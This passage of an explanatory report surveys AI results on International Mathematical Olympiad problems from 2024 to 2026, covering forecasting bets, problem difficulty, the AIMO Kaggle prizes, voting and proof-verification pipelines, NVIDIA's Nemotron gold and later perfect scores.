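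Under the scoring that Christiano proposed in 2022, Yudkowsky earns one bit of credit. Christiano had also written in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that gold in only some of the four years, without the hardest problems, would change his views in the same direction as a stronger result, but by less. The 2025 results were of this weaker kind. Before the 2025 contest, he conceded on Manifold that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He thought he had also kept his forecast too low because he wanted to stay consistent with his first, hasty estimate.

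### The hardest problem

Christiano's 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem has to be judged separately. Under his rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was Problem 6, a combinatorics problem that neither company's model solved. In 2024 it was Problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve.

Christiano's prediction was right, but he gets little credit for it. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it, so the two had no bet on it. Even against someone who had said 8%, Christiano's 4% would gain him only log₂(96/92), or about 0.06 bit.

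His predictions about which problems machines would find easy were more accurate than the probability he gave. He had expected them to manage Problems 1 and 4, geometry, and many problems about functions or whole-number equations. In 2025 the solved problems were 1 and 4, a geometry problem, a problem about functions on the whole numbers, and an algebra problem. He was less accurate about the kind of machine. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year when 28 points were enough, but the winners were language models in a year that required 35.

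### How hard was the 2025 paper?

Epoch AI argued that the gold-medal results taught us little about what AI could do. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 25 is medium and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Field | Chen's rating | What the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through it |
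| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Took the obvious route, as people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Took the obvious route, as people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Took the obvious route, as people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 paper had five problems rated 25 or lower for difficulty and one rated 50. Only one other paper since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems in that period were rated 50. AI had already solved problems rated above 25. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google's Deep Think solved one rated 30 from the American olympiad. The IMO results therefore showed only that the new models' ability lay somewhere in the wide range between 25 and 50.

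The proofs did not change Epoch AI's view. Problem 1 is about lines that cover a triangular grid of points. Once the grid is large enough, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so the problem reduces to the case of size three. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence, while both models used paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspects that the models lack the spatial intuition to see that the smaller triangle poses the same problem. In Problem 3, the given condition holds for every pair of positive whole numbers, and the problem becomes manageable once one tries prime numbers. More than 15% of contestants solved it, the most for any Problem 3 in at least ten years.

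Problem 6 was at the other extreme, and no language model found the right answer. The problem is easy to understand, but the obvious guess of 4,048 is far from the best possible answer. According to Wei, OpenAI's model recognised that it had no correct solution. Sequoia Capital presents this as an advance in reliability, because earlier models tended to produce plausible but wrong proofs.

Epoch AI's argument about the problems' difficulty is strong, but its own forecast shows that something unexpected happened. Before the contest, it gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve Problem 3 or 6 or produce a truly creative proof, and two models then solved Problem 3. That problem was easy, which explains much of the miss. Some readers replied that the real surprise was the kind of system, because many people had expected gold from a successor to AlphaProof and few had expected it from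 a language model writing ordinary prose. Brown said the result had surprised even many researchers at OpenAI.

Epoch AI also granted that the models had become more reliable. The models wrote five long proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no program could check. OpenAI's researchers hoped that the same training would help with other work that is hard to verify. A sceptic on LessWrong answered that mathematics is a poor test of this, because a proof can in principle be translated into a formal language and checked by machine, while most real-world decisions cannot. Proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers, but experts agree about them far more than about business plans.

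Many mathematicians doubted that the result revealed much about AI's ability to do research. Buzzard recalled arriving at Cambridge with his own IMO gold medal and being no help to the mathematicians there. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called it "pure fantasy" to expect world-class AI mathematicians within a year. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison, found the gold immensely impressive but noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with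 academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

### What public models could do

The two gold-level models were not available to the public in July 2025. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, gave the same IMO problems to publicly available models. *AI for Mathematics* (Gadgil, 2025) reports that MathArena described the results as "Not Even Bronze". The best of these models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31%, or about 13 points.

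MathArena had given the models considerable help. For each of four attempts at a problem, a model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, which took ten to a hundred times as much computing as writing a single solution. Riehl wrote that none of the public models produced a completely correct solution. But Epoch AI, in a more detailed account, reported that Gemini solved Problem 3 in at least one of its four attempts and came fairly close on Problems 4 and 5.

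More elaborate prompting seemed to close the gap. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang report gold-level results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, using a system of prompts that makes the model check and correct its own proofs. Gemini and Grok came out before the contest, so they could not have learned the solutions in training, but GPT-5 came out afterwards and might have. Epoch AI took the Gemini result as a sign that extra computing at test time gets a public model much of the way to gold.

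The weak point is the prompts, which, in the version that circulated in July, suggested induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. Chen's solution uses induction to get from a large triangle to a small one, so that hint supplied part of the idea. The creator of a small Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), rejected the result for this reason and resolved the market to no on 29 July. The creator argued that people who already know the solutions can steer a model towards them without meaning to. The creator also promised to refund everyone who had bet on yes, at twice their potential winnings, if one of those models, given exactly the same prompts, won gold on the 2025 paper and gold or nearly gold in 2026.

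## How did open models get from Numina's win to gold level?

Every problem in the AIMO Prize's first three competitions, known as progress prizes, had a whole number as its answer. An entry scored a point by producing that number and did not have to include a proof. Open models improved quickly at this between 2024 and 2026, but to reach IMO gold they also had to write proofs that a marker would accept.

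### Answers without proofs

Entrants uploaded a program to Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, and Kaggle ran it on problems they had never seen. The program had no internet access, so the model had to fit on Kaggle's hardware. It also had to finish within a few hours. During the competition, a public leaderboard showed each team's score on one set of 50 problems. A private leaderboard, based on a different set, determined the prizes, so a team could not win by trying many small changes and keeping whichever happened to suit the public problems.

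A correct number is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than a proof. A model can compute the first few cases with a program, spot a pattern and submit the next number without knowing why the pattern holds. Buzzard, one of the prize's advisers, wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that he would happily give 0 points to a student who stated an answer without proof. He thought an answer was worth more in AIMO, where even finding one was meant to be hard. *MathArena* (2025) also criticises benchmarks that check only final answers, because the scores can mislead.

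### Numina's win in 2024

The first competition, AIMO1, ran from 1 April to 27 June 2024 with a prize pool of $1.048 million. XTX Markets reserved $253,952 for the top five teams and offered the rest to the first team to score at least 47 out of 50 on both leaderboards. According to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*, 1,161 teams took part. Numina, supported by the AI company Hugging Face, won $131,072 with 29 correct answers. Terence Tao presented the award at that year's IMO in Bath.

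Numina started from DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and trained it in two stages. The first stage used a large collection of problems with solutions in prose. The second used solutions that alternated between reasoning in words and short Python programs, and included each program's output.

The trained model solved problems in the same way. It reasoned for a few lines and wrote a program, which other software ran. The output or error message went back into the model's text, and the model continued from there. This method suits problems with numerical answers, because a program can count thousands of cases without error, which a language model usually can't do.

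The last step was majority voting, in which Numina's system submitted the most frequent answer from its attempts at each problem. Natapong Nitarach, who later competed in AIMO3, puts the number of attempts at 48 per problem in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026).

Voting helps when a model is right more often than not. Suppose each of three independent attempts has a 69% chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is 0.69³, or about 33%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.69² × 0.31, or about 44%. The majority is therefore right about 77% of the time, eight points better than a single attempt. If each attempt has only a 30% chance, the majority is right about 22% of the time, which is worse than not voting. In practice, wrong attempts often produce different numbers, so the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.

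### AIMO2 and the gap to closed models

A team from NVIDIA called NemoSkills won the second competition with 34 out of 50. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, the team was disheartened when its public score stopped improving in the last days, but it came first on the private problems. Its system had five hours on four L4 processors, a modest amount of computing power by the standards of AI companies.

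NemoSkills put much more work into training than Numina had, using 540,000 problems by Nitarach's count. It also developed GenSelect, in which a model compares several candidate solutions and picks one. Unlike a vote, which only counts answers, GenSelect can in principle pick a correct answer that most attempts missed.

In March 2025, OpenAI and the AIMO Prize tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's closed reasoning model o3, on AIMO2 problems. It scored between 43 and 47 out of 50. The two best open entries reached 35 on the same problems, even with better hardware than the competition had allowed, so Kaggle's hardware limits explained little of the gap. Nitarach makes a stronger claim about the same evaluation, that commercial models solved all 50 problems given enough computing power.

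### AIMO3 and the choice of model

The third competition attracted over 4,000 teams, according to *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an event page from Japan's National Institute of Informatics. *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a post on the Lean chat server, reports that someone had already scored 38 out of 50 by 1 December 2025. The prize was about $270,000 for first place and $1,589,248 for a score of 47.

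Nitarach entered with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that just fits on the single H100 processor available to each entry. The system attempted each problem eight times, using code, and chose an answer by weighted vote. It averaged 39.3 over 21 runs, more than NemoSkills' winning score on the previous year's problems, although Nitarach had done no training.

Nitarach then tried to improve the vote by giving the attempts different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, hoping to make their errors less correlated. Attempts that tend to make the same mistakes add less to a vote. N attempts whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6.

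Mixing instructions didn't work. The mixtures scored between 38 and 40, within the normal variation from run to run. An instruction to write code first looked promising when it scored 41, but two repeats scored 38 and 34.

Nitarach argues that the new instructions did not help because the errors were already uncorrelated, and the paper reports 19 estimates of the correlation, all negative. The estimates do not support this, because the paper's formula always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts at a problem when some are right and some are wrong, whatever the true correlation is. That is −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, which are the values in the paper. The competition scores still show that the instructions did not help.

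The choice of model mattered more than the instructions. With the same eight attempts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0, about eight points below the larger model, while most changes to the instructions moved the score by no more than two or three points. Giving the small model 32 attempts reduced its score to 26, because each attempt had less time.

Better selection among the model's answers might still have helped. The organisers found that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of the 50 private problems in at least one of 20 attempts, and about 49 in at least one of 100. Nitarach's best run, with eight attempts per problem, scored 42. The extra attempts explain some of the difference, but the model evidently found some correct answers that lost the vote. Nitarach suggests a verifier, a program or model that checks candidate answers, but did not test one.

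In April 2026 Nitarach gave 46 as the top leaderboard score. NII names Shuhei Kobayakawa as the author of the third-best solution, but neither source names the winner or gives the final winning score. NII puts the year's prizes at more than $2.5 million, which could mean that a team eventually reached 47. The figure could also include other AIMO contests or money that nobody won.

### Teaching models to judge proofs

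Majority voting doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same statement may have almost nothing in common. A system that writes many proofs needs some other way to tell which are correct, and no program can check them mechanically unless they are written in a formal language such as Lean.

DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model, in November 2025. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that DeepSeek trained a generator to write proofs, a verifier to judge them, and a meta-verifier to judge the verifier. The meta-verifier is there because a verifier can give a bad proof a low score for an invented reason, and a generator that learns from such criticism learns the wrong thing. DeepSeek reported complete solutions to five of the six IMO 2025 problems, which is gold level, but the attempt came months after the contest and was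 not officially marked.

Moshkov and colleagues at NVIDIA built on this design and officially entered the 2026 IMO. One of them, Igor Gitman, had been on the team that won AIMO2. Their system uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters. The first is the public release. The second was trained further on about 415,000 examples, 57% of them judgments of proofs and only 14% new proofs. The third was trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs for 9,597 problems that the public release had solved in some but not all of four attempts.

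For each problem, the three versions together wrote 384 proofs, following eight sets of instructions that suggested different strategies. The second and third versions then each judged every proof eight times, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal error. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were 1. If none passed, it took up to 16 of the best proofs, attached criticisms from the judges, and had the three versions write 192 revisions. It could go through up to eight such rounds. Finally, all three versions marked each surviving candidate from 0 to 7, as an IMO marker would, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average.

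In a test on 300 difficult proofs, this acceptance rule rejected 81% of the correct ones but accepted only about 1% of the incorrect ones. Requiring 14 favourable judgments instead of 16 raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 17%. NVIDIA preferred the strict rule because a wrongly rejected proof can still be revised, whereas accepting an incorrect one ends the search. NVIDIA calculated these error rates by treating the marks of a panel of three closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as correct, so the rates don't include mistakes that all the models share.

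The test also helps to explain why different training helped more than extra attempts. In the first round, doubling the third version's attempts from 128 to 256 raised the number of problems with an accepted proof from 13 to 14. Using about the same computing power for 64 attempts by the second version instead raised it to 15, and gave much better proofs on the remaining problems. Nitarach had given different instructions to one model, whereas NVIDIA's versions had learned different things.

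### Thirty points at IMO 2026

NVIDIA's system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold cutoff. Official IMO graders marked all six of its proofs. The system used no formal prover, outside tools or internet access.

| Problem | Points | GPU-hours until the submitted proof | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 43 | 487 |
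| 5 | 7 | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 613 | 1,246 |

Nemotron's four full-credit solutions earned 28 points, the same as Google DeepMind's silver-level score in 2024, when the gold cutoff was also 29. Nemotron passed the cutoff by earning one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Under the IMO Grand Challenge's rule of no partial credit, it would have missed gold.

The run used nearly 4,800 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour), equivalent to about 530 processors running for both 4.5-hour sessions. An AIMO3 entry had one processor for five hours to answer 50 questions. Few people could repeat NVIDIA's run, even though anyone can download its models.

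Most of that computing power added nothing to the score. The four complete proofs were ready within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions, and the other two submissions within 100. NVIDIA let the search for Problem 6 continue after the deadline, and after almost eight and a half hours it produced a proof. Independent mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme, gave it 4 points. Problem 3 did not improve.

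The system's own judges never unanimously accepted its proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which was some indication that the proofs were incomplete. However, the judges' average scores implied a total of about 32 points, and the panel of closed models made the same error when it marked the proofs afterwards. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. More rounds of checking by similar models would probably not remove it.

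### The perfect scores and what is open

In 2026, 30 points was not a high score for AI. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and RedNote, each announced a perfect 42, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. RedNote, which runs a social media app, said the IMO's organisers had graded its model's solutions and the rules banned human intervention. The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam.

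RedNote's model was dots-note-3.0. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported on 22 July that the company planned to make it open-source "in the near future". On 14 August RedNote released dots3-note preview, which has 280 billion parameters. NetEase's *刚刚，小红书开源dots3-note！IMO 42分满分同系列模型来了* (2026) says the preview belongs to the same series as the model that scored 42 at the IMO, so it may not be the same model. The Standard does not mention a public release of Huawei's system, Celia.

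Unofficial tests produced more high scores. According to The Standard, Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom Math, and to Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot AI. He reported that all four scored 42 points.

Cheap open-weight models also did well. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points at about 1/140 of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Cline ran the test in its own coding agent, though its graders did not know which model had written each proof.

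The software around a model can also make a large difference. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its maker's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, the system the report presents. This is consistent with Nitarach, who changed the instructions but kept the vote. Even so, the models below the frontier failed to solve Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs.

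### Has anyone won the grand prize?

The available sources don't show whether the AIMO Prize has awarded its $5 million grand prize. NII's total of just over $2.5 million for the year is too small to include it, but NII published that figure around the time of the 2026 IMO, so it may not reflect a later award.

Nemotron looks like a plausible candidate for the prize. It reached the official gold cutoff with readable proofs that experts marked, and NVIDIA released its two specialist models, training data, code and submitted solutions. But the prize also requires an AIMO-approved competition, and XTX Markets' published design principles leave unclear whether the IMO's own marking of AI systems counts as one. Moshkov and colleagues mention the AIMO Prize only in a footnote and do not claim the money.

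In June 2026, the AIMO Prize announced a contest for fully open models in the format that the grand prize calls for. It could be a trial run for the grand prize, but the announcement gives no purpose and does not mention that prize. Entrants may build only on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus model families, which rules out Nemotron, gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models.
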